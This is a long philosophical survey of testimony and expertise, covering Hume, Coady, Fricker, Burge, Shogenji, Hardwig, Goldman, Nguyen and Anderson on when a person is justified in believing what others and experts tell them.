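In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady asked whose observations Hume meant. If Hume meant mankind's observations, a hearer knows nearly all of them only through other people's reports, so her evidence for trusting testimony is itself testimony. If he meant the hearer's own observations, she has made far too few to justify trusting testimony. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, calls this the circular-or-scarce objection.

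Hume seems to have relied on other people's observations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady found several passages in which Hume did so. In discussing miracles, for example, Hume says that nobody in any age or country has observed a dead man come to life, which he could not have learned from his own observations.

A reductionist such as Hume cannot use Alston's defence of circular arguments, even if the circular argument for testimony is a good one. The defence works only if a source can justify people's beliefs before they have any justification for thinking it reliable. Someone who defended testimony in this way would be saying that people may trust testimony by default, which Hume denied.

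Some of Hume's defenders think Coady has misread him. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* argues that Hume's view is better than Coady's own, and Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that Hume's readers have misunderstood what he thought people learn from experience. On Faulkner's reading, people learn about human nature, and this knowledge justifies their trust. For instance, a hearer who knows that making false statements tends to damage people's reputations, and that most people want to avoid this, has a reason to believe a stranger whose statements she has never checked. But as Shogenji points out, Coady can ask whether she learned these facts from her own dealings with people or from what others told her.

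To show how little people check for themselves, Coady observes that many have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant. The encyclopedia quotes Van Cleve's reply that he has confirmed thousands of reports, from the existence of the Taj Mahal to the presence of beer in the fridge. Van Cleve says the number of successful checks matters, not the share of all reports he has checked. Statistics partly supports him. If a hearer checks 1,000 randomly chosen reports and finds 950 true, the share of true reports among all those she has heard is very probably within about one and a half percentage points of 95%, whether she has heard ten thousand or ten million.

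But the reports people check are not a random sample. A hearer can look in the fridge to check a report about what is in it, but she cannot check a report about Greece 2,500 years ago. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that testimony is too varied for success with one sort of report to support trust in the other. A small sample would be enough if testimony were a natural kind like copper, since testing one piece of copper shows how copper behaves everywhere. Michaelian (2008) considers this possibility but notes that being a natural kind would not by itself make testimony probably true. Testimony also seems unlikely to be a natural kind, since the same speaker's accuracy varies so much with the subject. Coady's objection therefore leaves people with good evidence for everyday reports, but not for everything they hear.

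### Judging one speaker at a time

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can establish the general reliability of testimony without relying on testimony, but denies that anyone needs to. According to her *local reductionism*, a hearer needs a reason to trust this speaker on this occasion. Knowing that most statements are true is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A hearer can reasonably believe a notoriously inaccurate man about what he had for breakfast, and doubt a normally careful one about something he is emotionally involved in.

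Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy in making a statement if he is sincere and competent. He is competent if the statement would be true were he to make it sincerely. The hearer monitors him for signs of dishonesty, often unconsciously, and may take him to be sincere if she finds none. She may presume competence in the same way on everyday matters, such as his name or what is in front of him. People are often wrong about other subjects, so there she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances.

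In *In defence of gullibility*, Michaelian (2010) concludes from psychological research that monitoring speakers for signs of dishonesty is no more reliable than blind trust. If liars seem honest as often as truthful people do, an honest manner has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of honesty. Michaelian accepts Fricker's argument that hearers need reasons to trust a speaker, but denies that monitoring supplies them. Because of research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory, he is only moderately pessimistic about how much people can know from testimony.

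A hearer's good reasons to trust a speaker may come from other people. Suppose a patient trusts a pharmacist because she knows that pharmacists train for years and can lose their licences. She probably learned both facts from others. For Fricker, the patient's reasons are not circular as long as they don't depend on this pharmacist's word. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines reductionism as requiring reasons that do not ultimately rest on any testimony, and the patient's reasons don't meet that requirement.

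Fricker accepts that people acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simple trust in infancy. She thinks it is a mistake to try to justify all of this at once from outside, because people can only assess their beliefs from within the beliefs they already have. Relying on existing beliefs is a sensible way to decide whether to believe a pharmacist, but it does not answer Hume's question about what justifies trust in testimony as a whole. Shogenji adds that Fricker's presumptions of sincerity and competence make her view hard to distinguish from anti-reductionism.

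Smith (2023) argues in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs* that anti-reductionism is wrong because hearers cannot help drawing on background memories and beliefs whenever they accept what someone says. Since much of that background came from other people, his argument supports Fricker's position better than Hume's.

### Young children

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives the example of a five-year-old whose father tells her that Australia is a large country. She doesn't reason that he has usually been right before, and Plantinga adds that she could not have reasoned this way when she formed her first beliefs from testimony. Graham treats such children as a test case for reductionism in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*. He takes reductionism to require that a hearer have reasons for trust, that sources other than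 testimony justify those reasons, and that she use them. Children who are just learning to talk don't meet these requirements, yet he thinks their beliefs from testimony are warranted.

Lackey replies that children too young to weigh reasons for trusting a speaker are also too young to weigh reasons against it, so they are equally a problem for anti-reductionists, who hold that defeaters can remove the right to trust. Psychologists have also found that children trust some people more than others. Graham argues that neither point vindicates reductionism.

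Van Cleve accepts that young children's beliefs from testimony have only a practical justification. On this view, an adult is justified in believing what her father told her about Australia when she was a child only if she has since acquired better evidence, as most adults probably have. In later work, Fricker requires adults, but not children, to have reasons for trusting testimony. This makes her view more plausible, but it also means that adults acquired much of what they now use to judge speakers through default trust in childhood.

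### Trust by default

Reid observed that people trust others most in childhood and that experience later limits this trust. If trust came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would be weakest in childhood and grow as people learned more. He concluded that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them and to tell the truth themselves. On this view, testimony resembles perception, which Alston thought could justify beliefs without a prior argument for its reliability. But a natural disposition to believe others doesn't justify believing them if they usually speak falsely, so Reid's case depends on the claim that people are naturally truthful. Observations can count for or against that claim, even if children don't need to have made them to be justified in believing others.

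Tyler Burge tried to avoid this dependence in *Content Preservation* (1993). He held that a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. He argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources normally aim at truth. Burge compares hearing a statement with reading a mathematical proof. The reader needs her eyes to follow the proof, but what she sees is not part of her reason for believing the theorem. Whether this entitlement covers the fluent statements of an AI system is a further question.

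A competent liar is also intelligible and rational. Burge answers that lying serves the liar's special interests and conflicts with reason's function of presenting the truth. This may show that a lie needs a special motive, but not that such motives are rare. How much an intelligible statement should raise a hearer's confidence depends partly on how often people have such motives, which is an empirical question.

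Fricker calls default trust a charter for the gullible. She argues that we know from common sense that false statements are frequent, especially on some subjects, so someone's saying something is by itself a poor reason to believe it. Lackey gives the example of a person who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Believing the notebook seems irrational, because although the reader has no reason to doubt it, they also have no reason to think that aliens use English words as we do or write sincerely.

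Anti-reductionists have several replies. In *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, Perrine argues that a counterexample of Lackey's fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel case about perception, in which someone suddenly finds himself in a strange place and seems to see ordinary objects just outside a window. For all he knows, the window is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If he is entitled to trust his eyesight without ruling this out, it is unclear why the reader must rule out the corresponding possibilities for the notebook. A critic can answer that he isn't entitled to trust it either, since he too is outside the conditions in which he normally uses it.

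Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that anti-reductionists can also require hearers to be sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness. This requirement makes hearers who trust by default less gullible, but it brings the view so close to Fricker's that the remaining disagreement may be mostly about labels.

A hearer can bootstrap even while watching for warning signs. If she believes a stranger by default and finds no such signs, she will credit him with a perfect track record whether or not he is reliable. Anti-reductionists therefore need to restrict what hearers may infer from beliefs they hold by default, as defenders of basic knowledge do for perception.

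### Taking responsibility for what one says

Richard Moran and others think both sides have overlooked what a speaker does in telling someone something. Suppose a man notices sand on his friend's shoes and learns from it that she has been to the beach. The sand is evidence, and he could use it even if she wanted to hide where she had been. If she *tells* him that she went to the beach, she invites him to rely on her and takes responsibility for being right. If she is wrong, he can blame her, and if someone challenges his belief, he can refer the challenger to her. According to *assurance views*, her taking responsibility gives him a reason to believe her that differs in kind from evidence. This explains why she might feel insulted if he said he believed her only because people her age are usually right about such things.

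It is less clear why a speaker's taking responsibility for a statement makes it likely to be true. A fool on Barnett's island could sincerely give his word and still be wrong half the time. Lackey also objects that an eavesdropper can have as much reason to believe the speaker as the person addressed does, although the speaker has promised the eavesdropper nothing. A defender could say that people take more care when they will have to answer for their mistakes. That is probably true, but it makes the assurance a form of evidence, and a hearer who relies on it is using what she knows about people, as Hume thought she should.

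### Testing reports and reliability together

Coady also argued that a hearer must assume testimony is reliable before she can understand any of it. Suppose a traveller guesses that "amer" means "bitter" in the local language. She can test her guess by noticing whether people say "amer" when they taste something she finds bitter, but this works only if what they say is mostly true. If Coady is right, it seems absurd to demand that a hearer find evidence of testimony's reliability before assuming it.

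Shogenji replies that the traveller can treat the reliability of testimony as a hypothesis, without presuming that it is true, and test it together with her translation. Let I be the hypothesis that "amer" means "bitter", C the hypothesis that testimony is generally reliable, and O the observation that someone says "amer" on tasting something bitter. B stands for her background beliefs, with C removed. Then by the rules of probability:

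if P(O | I & C & B) > P(O | B), then P(I & C | O & B) > P(I & C | B)

So if the two hypotheses together make the remark more probable, the remark raises the probability that both are true, and she has not used C as a premise.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 10% for I and 50% for C and treats them as independent, so the probability of both is 5%. If both are true, people who taste something bitter say "amer" 90% of the time, and otherwise they say it 10% of the time. The table shows what she should think after successive remarks.

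| Remarks heard | Probability of I and C together | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 64% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% |

Shogenji writes that the probabilities of the translation and of general reliability rise together, as they do here, but his formula guarantees a rise only in the probability that both hold. If reliable speakers who meant something else by "amer" would never say it of bitter food, the first remark would lower the probability of C from 50% to 47%, because it would rule out the possibility that C is true and "amer" means something else. A second remark would raise it to 89%.

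Shogenji infers that by the time even a young child can understand what people say, she has enough evidence to justify trusting it. Parents help by naming things that she can see for herself. But Shogenji allows inferences that the child could not make herself, so he shows only that her trust is *justifiable*. He does not meet Graham's demand that she actually use her reasons. Graham and Plantinga also reject Coady's claim that understanding requires an assumption of reliability. If they are right, a child might understand testimony without having evidence that it is reliable, although Coady's argument would also fail.

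Shogenji uses the same method to answer the circular-or-scarce objection. Suppose a woman hears that it is snowing in Maine and checks by looking at the roof of a southbound train. Her only reason to believe the train came from Maine is that people have told her southbound trains usually do, so her check seems circular. Shogenji counts as evidence only the fact that people *said* these things, leaving open whether they were right. If testimony is generally reliable, she has good reason to expect snow on the roof, and otherwise she doesn't. Seeing snow there therefore supports the reliability of testimony.

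This is not bootstrapping, because the woman takes neither report as true and the roof could have been bare. Roxanne took every reading as true, so she could only record a match. People unintentionally make similar checks whenever they act on what others have told them and things turn out as expected. Each success may be weak evidence, but a hundred independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, have a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 14,000. When things don't turn out as expected, that counts as evidence against the reliability of testimony.

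These observations fit the hypothesis that testimony is generally reliable and the hypothesis that it is reliable only when hearers can observe the consequences, since both predict snow on the roof. Hearers can check more than Coady's examples suggest. A passenger who lands in Lisbon on time, for instance, has evidence that geographers and engineers are reliable. But little she will ever see depends on whether historians are right about an ancient battle. To extend her trust to them, she has to assume that people are about as accurate when she cannot catch their mistakes as when she can.

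### Whether testimony is a basic source

Testimony is basic in Alston's sense if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from testimony. The argument for default trust does not settle whether this is so, because people might have a right to trust testimony without argument and still be able to support its reliability from other sources. Robert Audi argues that they can do so in principle, since they can check testimony with their senses and memory, whereas they cannot check their senses or memory without using them. Critics answer that people also use testimony to check perception, as when a woman who sees a strange light asks a bystander whether he sees it too. But she has to hear his answer, so her check still relies on perception.

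A particular speaker is therefore not a basic source, and neither is testimony about the contents of fridges. Shogenji's argument extends this to testimony on any subject that has enough consequences a hearer can observe. His premises are that people have said certain things and that the hearer has seen certain things, and she does not have to take anyone's word for either. It does not matter that other people taught her the language she reasons in because, as with Burge's proof, she may need a source to reach a conclusion without using that source as a premise.

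Testimony may still be a basic source of justification for claims about the distant past, or about anything else whose consequences a listener will never observe. She can compare historians or ask how they work, but she has to take someone's word for most of what she learns by doing so.

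## Trusting experts one cannot check

A reader who compares two historians' accounts of an ancient battle is judging people who know far more about it than she does. Most people are in the same position when they rely on doctors, engineers or physicists. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes many things for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity theory is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he studied. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, and that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with worse beliefs.

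### Believing without having the evidence

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient hasn't done the tests, doesn't know how to do them, couldn't judge whether someone else had done them well, and might not understand the results. But she may have good reason to believe that the cardiologist has looked into it properly. Hardwig claims that a person has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that *someone else* has good reasons to believe it. He argues that otherwise a very large share of people's beliefs would be irrational, because people in a complex society together know far more than any one of them could learn, and that people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

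Hardwig adds that the patient's reasons are not evidence about her heart. In his view, they show only that the cardiologist knows what he is talking about, and the case for the diagnosis is no stronger once she has heard of it. This is an odd use of the word "evidence". If a cardiologist is more likely to call a heartbeat harmless when it is harmless than when it is not, his saying so has a likelihood ratio above 1 and gives the patient evidence that hers is harmless. It would add little for someone who already had the test results and could interpret them equally well, which may be what Hardwig means. He says most of his argument needs only the weaker point that the patient's reasons depend on the cardiologist's.

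Hardwig thinks that a conscientious patient who reads about hearts for a week and then makes up her own mind would be replacing a trained judgement with a crude one, though Kant made "think for oneself" one of his rules for avoiding error. Suppose the cardiologist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions like this one correctly, the patient answers 60% correctly after her reading, and their mistakes are unrelated. He will be right and she wrong 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and she will be right and he wrong 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, she has a one in seven chance of being right.

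A patient may still raise objections to her cardiologist's advice, but Hardwig thinks only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether they are good. If the cardiologist dismisses an objection that still seems sound to her, she may have to accept that it isn't. Hardwig does let her refuse to defer if she has reason to distrust the cardiologist himself, because he profits from the treatment, is lying, or is covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another cardiologist, who could examine his arguments instead. If experts disagree and she can't find out which of them are better, Hardwig thinks she should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing without a rational basis.

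All this applies only once the patient has found a real expert. Hardwig concedes that the patient could detect only the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. She can ask other doctors about her cardiologist, but then she is relying on their judgment.

### A paper with ninety-nine authors

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. One of them, William Bugg, told him how they did it. The physicists and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched millions of photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing about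 a third of the data.

No one person could have done all this, and Hardwig says that many co-authors on such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that their results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Even a physicist who lived long enough to do everything alone would have wasted his time, because Bugg expected another team to find a considerably better technique within three years.

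Hardwig sees two ways to describe what the team achieved. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it or even fully understanding it, or the team knows the result although no member does. He suggests that people may find the second easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it. The choice makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe the paper, because on either description each physicist had to trust colleagues whose work he had not checked and often could not have checked.

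That trust has to be very well placed. If a result depends on 50 separate pieces of work, each with a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 61%, unless people catch one another's mistakes. Physicists do catch some mistakes. According to Bugg, a few people drafted the paper, and the team then met to argue about how they had analysed the data. A physicist who cannot check the whole experiment may be able to check the part closest to his own, so he has a kind of evidence about his colleagues that a patient lacks about her cardiologist.

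In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argues that trust in experts rests on their character. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements without repeating them is counting on that colleague to have been honest and careful. Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments, and Hardwig notes that they are horrified to discover that a colleague has committed fraud.

Good character is not enough to make an expert reliable, since an honest and careful astrologer is still wrong about the future. It may not be necessary either. A vain and selfish physicist may report his data accurately because he expects others to expose him if he doesn't. Hardwig himself wrote in 1985 that bias matters less among peers because they will detect it. He could still answer that the threat of exposure works only if enough other physicists are honest and careful, so science depends on its members'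 character even if a particular result does not.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to Hardwig's description of this trust as blind. In 1991 Hardwig first called it "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification. Goldman points out that if a layperson's trust is blind, it is hard to see how it could be justified. He thinks a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. Hardwig's 1985 formula allowed for this, but he said little about where she could get such reasons, beyond asking more experts.

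### A novice and two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman takes up this question for cases where two supposed experts disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has a large number of true beliefs about a subject, many more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions about it.

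Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall. One engineer tells her the foundations are moving, and another tells her the crack is harmless. Burge's principle that people are entitled to accept what others tell them doesn't help her choose, because it supports both engineers equally and they can't both be right. A third engineer could compare their opinions with his own, but the homeowner has no opinions about foundations that she would trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the engineers' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the engineers' interests and biases, and their track records.

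She can begin with the engineers' arguments. If one of them says that the crack is wider at the top than at the bottom, she can look. Goldman calls such statements *exoteric*. If he says that this kind of clay shrinks enough in a dry summer to shift a wall, she can't tell whether he is right. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice usually can't judge how well they support the conclusion either. But she can observe how the engineers argue. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks she has some evidence that the first knows more.

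To use this evidence, she has to trust that a reply that sounds like an answer really is one. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, uses an example to show how far a novice can get. An opponent of evolution claims that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the opponent simply repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist. But if he had replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, his reply would have had the right form, and a listener would have needed to know some zoology to see that it was false.

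Goldman also warns against judging experts by quick and confident delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without knowing more. The legal scholar Scott Brewer adds that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay highly for it, as in courts that hear rival expert witnesses.

### Counting experts

Suppose ten more engineers agree that the foundations are moving. Goldman thinks that whether the homeowner should side with the majority depends on how the engineers formed their opinions. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once someone knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is no further evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of the agreement is 1. This holds for every additional follower, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

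Even a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru may add no evidence. If he agrees 80% of the time, and is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, his agreement is worthless as evidence. It counts only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right. An engineer who takes her own measurements meets this condition, and so does one who searches a colleague's report for mistakes and finds none. Goldman therefore does not require experts to work in isolation.

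The homeowner needs some reason to think that the ten engineers reached their opinions in one of these ways. Goldman allows that people can often presume this of scientists, because they may expect scientists to criticise one another. But experts in the same field often learn from the same people, as two AI systems may learn from the same texts, so they may share mistakes without having copied each other. When experts disagree, a small group of careful, independent experts may be better evidence than a large group that follows a few leaders. Goldman would not give creationism more credence if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

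To apply his advice, a novice has to know whether an expert who reads a colleague's work would notice a mistake in it. That depends on the expert's competence, which the novice was trying to assess by counting.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion that depends on someone else's can sometimes add evidence. He holds that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples, such as people repeating a rumour, are unconvincing. A follower's choice of guru could be evidence that the guru is reliable. Suppose that half of all gurus are good and are right 90% of the time, that the other half are right 50% of the time, and that a sensible man is four times as likely to follow a good one. A guru picked at random has an expected reliability of 70%. If the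 sensible man follows him, the probability that he is good rises to 80% and his expected reliability to 82%.

Goldman could answer that this evidence comes from the man's choice of guru. Someone who already knows about that choice learns nothing more when the man agrees with the guru on a particular question. With this answer, Goldman's calculation still holds, but his practical advice is weaker, because a novice who discovers that an expert has many followers may not have known about their choice beforehand. Her conclusion should depend on why people follow experts in that field. Engineers may follow a colleague because his buildings stay up, while people may follow a spiritual leader because he is charming.

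In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey also defends giving weight to how many people agree. Her position is easiest to support when those people rely on someone else's opinion but watch for signs that he is wrong. If they would have stopped agreeing when they saw such a sign, their continued agreement is evidence that they saw none. Goldman's condition already allows for this. Neither probability theory nor the guru example can show how many real followers are as uncritical as the guru's.

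### Credentials

The homeowner could ask other engineers about her two engineers instead of about the crack, or check whether both have professional licences. Goldman calls people who assess other experts *meta-experts*. He treats a degree or licence as a kind of agreement, because examiners award it to candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the basic claims that the examiners consider correct.

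A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it. A college of astrologers could set difficult examinations, fail most candidates and keep a register of qualified members. Its diploma would show that a graduate had learned astrology, but not that he could predict anything. If the homeowner trusts engineers' licences because engineers say their examinations are rigorous, she is judging engineers by their own word. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental-health professionals was very much in doubt, although their profession attached great importance to credentials.

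Courts have a similar problem. From 1923 to 1993, the leading American test for scientific testimony was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this test with criteria that included general acceptance and peer review, so judges still consult other experts' opinions. Astrologers generally accept astrological methods, so a judge also needs a way to decide which fields to accept testimony from.

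### Interests and biases

The homeowner may find it easier to learn what the engineers stand to gain. If the engineer who says the foundations are moving also sells foundation repairs, the homeowner has a reason to prefer the other engineer's opinion. This holds even if the first engineer is sincere, because people's interests can distort what they believe.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that examined reports on new cancer drugs. The researchers found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures suggest that a reader learns little when a company-sponsored study does not criticise the drug, since 95% of them do not. They do not prove that the companies' researchers were biased, because companies may have chosen to pay for studies of more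 promising drugs.

Common sense can make a novice wary of someone who recommends repairs he sells. But to know how much a particular interest distorts experts' opinions, she needs studies of its effect. If the experts are medical researchers and the studies are medical research, she is relying on medical researchers to tell her when to trust medical researchers. Her difficulty is greatest when a whole field has the same bias. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. A novice would probably hear of this only from experts in rival fields, who compete for the same money.

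Comparing interests also requires that one expert seem less biased than the other. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do if every expert may be biased, or if they can't tell which ones are. He suspects people are usually in this situation.

### How a statement becomes checkable

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. But it seems at first that she could find out how often an engineer has been right about foundations only if she already knew the right answers, and then she would not be a novice.

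Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell. If people have repeatedly seen eclipses that an astronomer predicted, they can infer that she has some special way of finding out, even if they have no idea what it is. The homeowner can do something similar by asking about houses that her engineers inspected ten years ago. If an engineer said that a wall would not move and it has since fallen down, she can tell he was wrong without knowing any engineering.

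Unlike Roxanne with her fuel gauge, these people have an independent check, because they can see for themselves whether the sky goes dark. They must trust whoever recorded the prediction, but they don't need to trust that person about astronomy.

A success is stronger evidence of expertise when it would be harder to achieve by luck. If a town will see one total eclipse in a century, a person who picks a day at random from that century has about one chance in 36,500 of naming the right one. But if 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only about him will be impressed. Goldman points out that experts often succeed at tasks with innumerable possible answers, such as choosing a treatment from thousands of medicines or landing a spacecraft on the moon. He also says that the comparison with untreated cases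 matters. A patient's recovery is not evidence of her doctor's skill if she would have recovered just as quickly without him.

Most novices will never see most experts' records, and a juror cannot leave the court to look for them. But a few checked records can support trust in many more people. Someone with good evidence that certain engineers are experts has some reason to trust the engineers they train and the colleagues they recommend. Their licences then provide evidence of expertise that the astrologers' diplomas do not, because the chain of people vouching for one another begins with someone whose success outsiders could observe.

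A good record still has to be relevant. An astronomer who is always right about eclipses may be wrong about how the first stars formed, which no layperson will ever be able to check by looking. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's project more broadly, though it accepts that he had very good reasons to assess the experts rather than the issue itself, since experts are much better placed than novices to settle it. Abandoning the problem would lead back to Hardwig's advice to suspend judgement when experts disagree, which is sensible for a spectator but less helpful to someone whose wall may be about to fall down.

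### Cognitive islands

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks what happens in domains where outsiders never see experts' successes. He calls a domain *obvious* if an average adult can see whether its experts succeed. Car repair is obvious because the owner can see whether the car starts. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious, since planes rarely crash. A domain is *subtle* if only experts can tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated nonsense.

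People can sometimes assess a subtle domain through its connections with an obvious one, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *indirect calibration*. Nguyen cannot assess particle physics, but he can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists. This gives a layperson some reason to believe the paper with 99 authors, but less than it may seem to. Working reactors mainly support the parts of physics that engineers use, and engineers can build reactors without knowing how often light produces charmed particles.

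A domain that is subtle and has no such connections is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are likely examples. He allows that there may be no perfect islands but argues that some domains come close. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been nearly impossible for outsiders to check.

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral advice is useless because only moral experts can recognise a moral expert, and they don't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. A lecturer who has to decide quickly what to do about a student's plagiarism may ask a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions as him, but much faster. A man who knows that he is insensitive about race may defer on that subject to someone whose judgement he has found sound on other moral questions.

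Nguyen argues that a person who tests advisers against her own opinions can still have reason to think one knows more than she does. If she only counted disagreements, she would treat each one as the adviser's mistake, but she can also notice how they come to agree. If a teacher keeps producing arguments that change her mind, and her earlier opinions then look naive, that suggests he knows more. She needs enough judgement to tell a better argument from a merely persuasive one, because a clever charlatan could also keep changing her mind.

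This dependence on one's own judgement leads to what Nguyen calls a *runaway echo chamber*. Suppose a woman's answers to yes-or-no moral questions are right 70% of the time. She compares two advisers, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 10% of the time. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, she will agree with the good adviser on 66% of questions and with the bad one on 34%, so she will prefer the good one. But if her own answers are right only 30% of the time, the figures reverse. She will choose the bad adviser, who will confirm many of her mistakes, and she may use her worsened judgement to choose her next adviser.

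An adviser's agreement with her is evidence of something, because he could have disagreed. But it is evidence that he is a good adviser only if her own judgement is better than chance, and on an island she has no independent way to check that.

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* defines an ordinary echo chamber as one in which people have actively excluded and discredited other voices. A runaway echo chamber can form without anyone doing this, and the person inside it may be neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen thinks that someone with a moderately reliable moral sense may well choose a good adviser, whereas a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who makes him worse. The two could not settle their differences by consulting a moral expert, because they would not agree on who the experts were. Nguyen draws here on Sarah McGrath's observation that there is no moral equivalent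 of an eye test.

### What laypeople can find out

Anderson is more hopeful about science. She argues that anyone with a secondary education and access to the web can decide which scientists to believe, even without understanding their work. She proposes that people assess the scientists' expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, and then check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson ranks speakers' expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, and people with science degrees in remote subjects are only just above them. Scientists who regularly publish in the field rank much higher, and those who lead the field or whose work other experts use rank higher still. Evidence against a person's honesty includes conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations taken out of context. People are unresponsive if they avoid peer review, refuse to share data for no good reason,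 or repeat refuted claims without answering the refutations. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus.

She applied these criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. She found a review in which 75% of papers on climate science endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signatories claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* contacted a sample of 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

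Anderson also compared how each side dealt with mistakes. In 2003 two critics attacked a reconstruction of the past thousand years' temperatures that showed a steep recent rise. The National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work using better data. According to Anderson, opponents kept alleging fraud in the original paper as if none of this had happened. A layperson can follow these events without being able to check the reconstruction itself.

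Anderson's criteria don't remove the circularity that Goldman found in credentials. Scientists decide which papers to publish, which colleagues to cite and who wins the prizes, and a well-organised school of astrologers could do the same. Anderson counts it against dissenters on climate change that they had not submitted their views to scientific journals or had failed to get them published. This is good evidence if reviewers are fair, but reviewers in a field with a shared bias would also reject sound criticism. Her requirement that the people who agree be diverse in their expertise, evidence and methods partly answers this problem, since such people are less likely to share a mistake. Her questions about honesty also help, because a layperson can often answer them without trusting the field. For example, a layperson who knows no climatology can still see that someone has counted signatures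 from people who never studied the climate.

Although Anderson thinks these assessments are easy to make, she found that many Americans were not making them. The share who believed that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010, while scientists became more certain of it. She partly blames journalists. One analysis found that nearly 60% of articles on climate change in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. She also blames people's tendency to talk mostly to those who agree with them, and to judge an expert by whether the expert's conclusions fit their own values.

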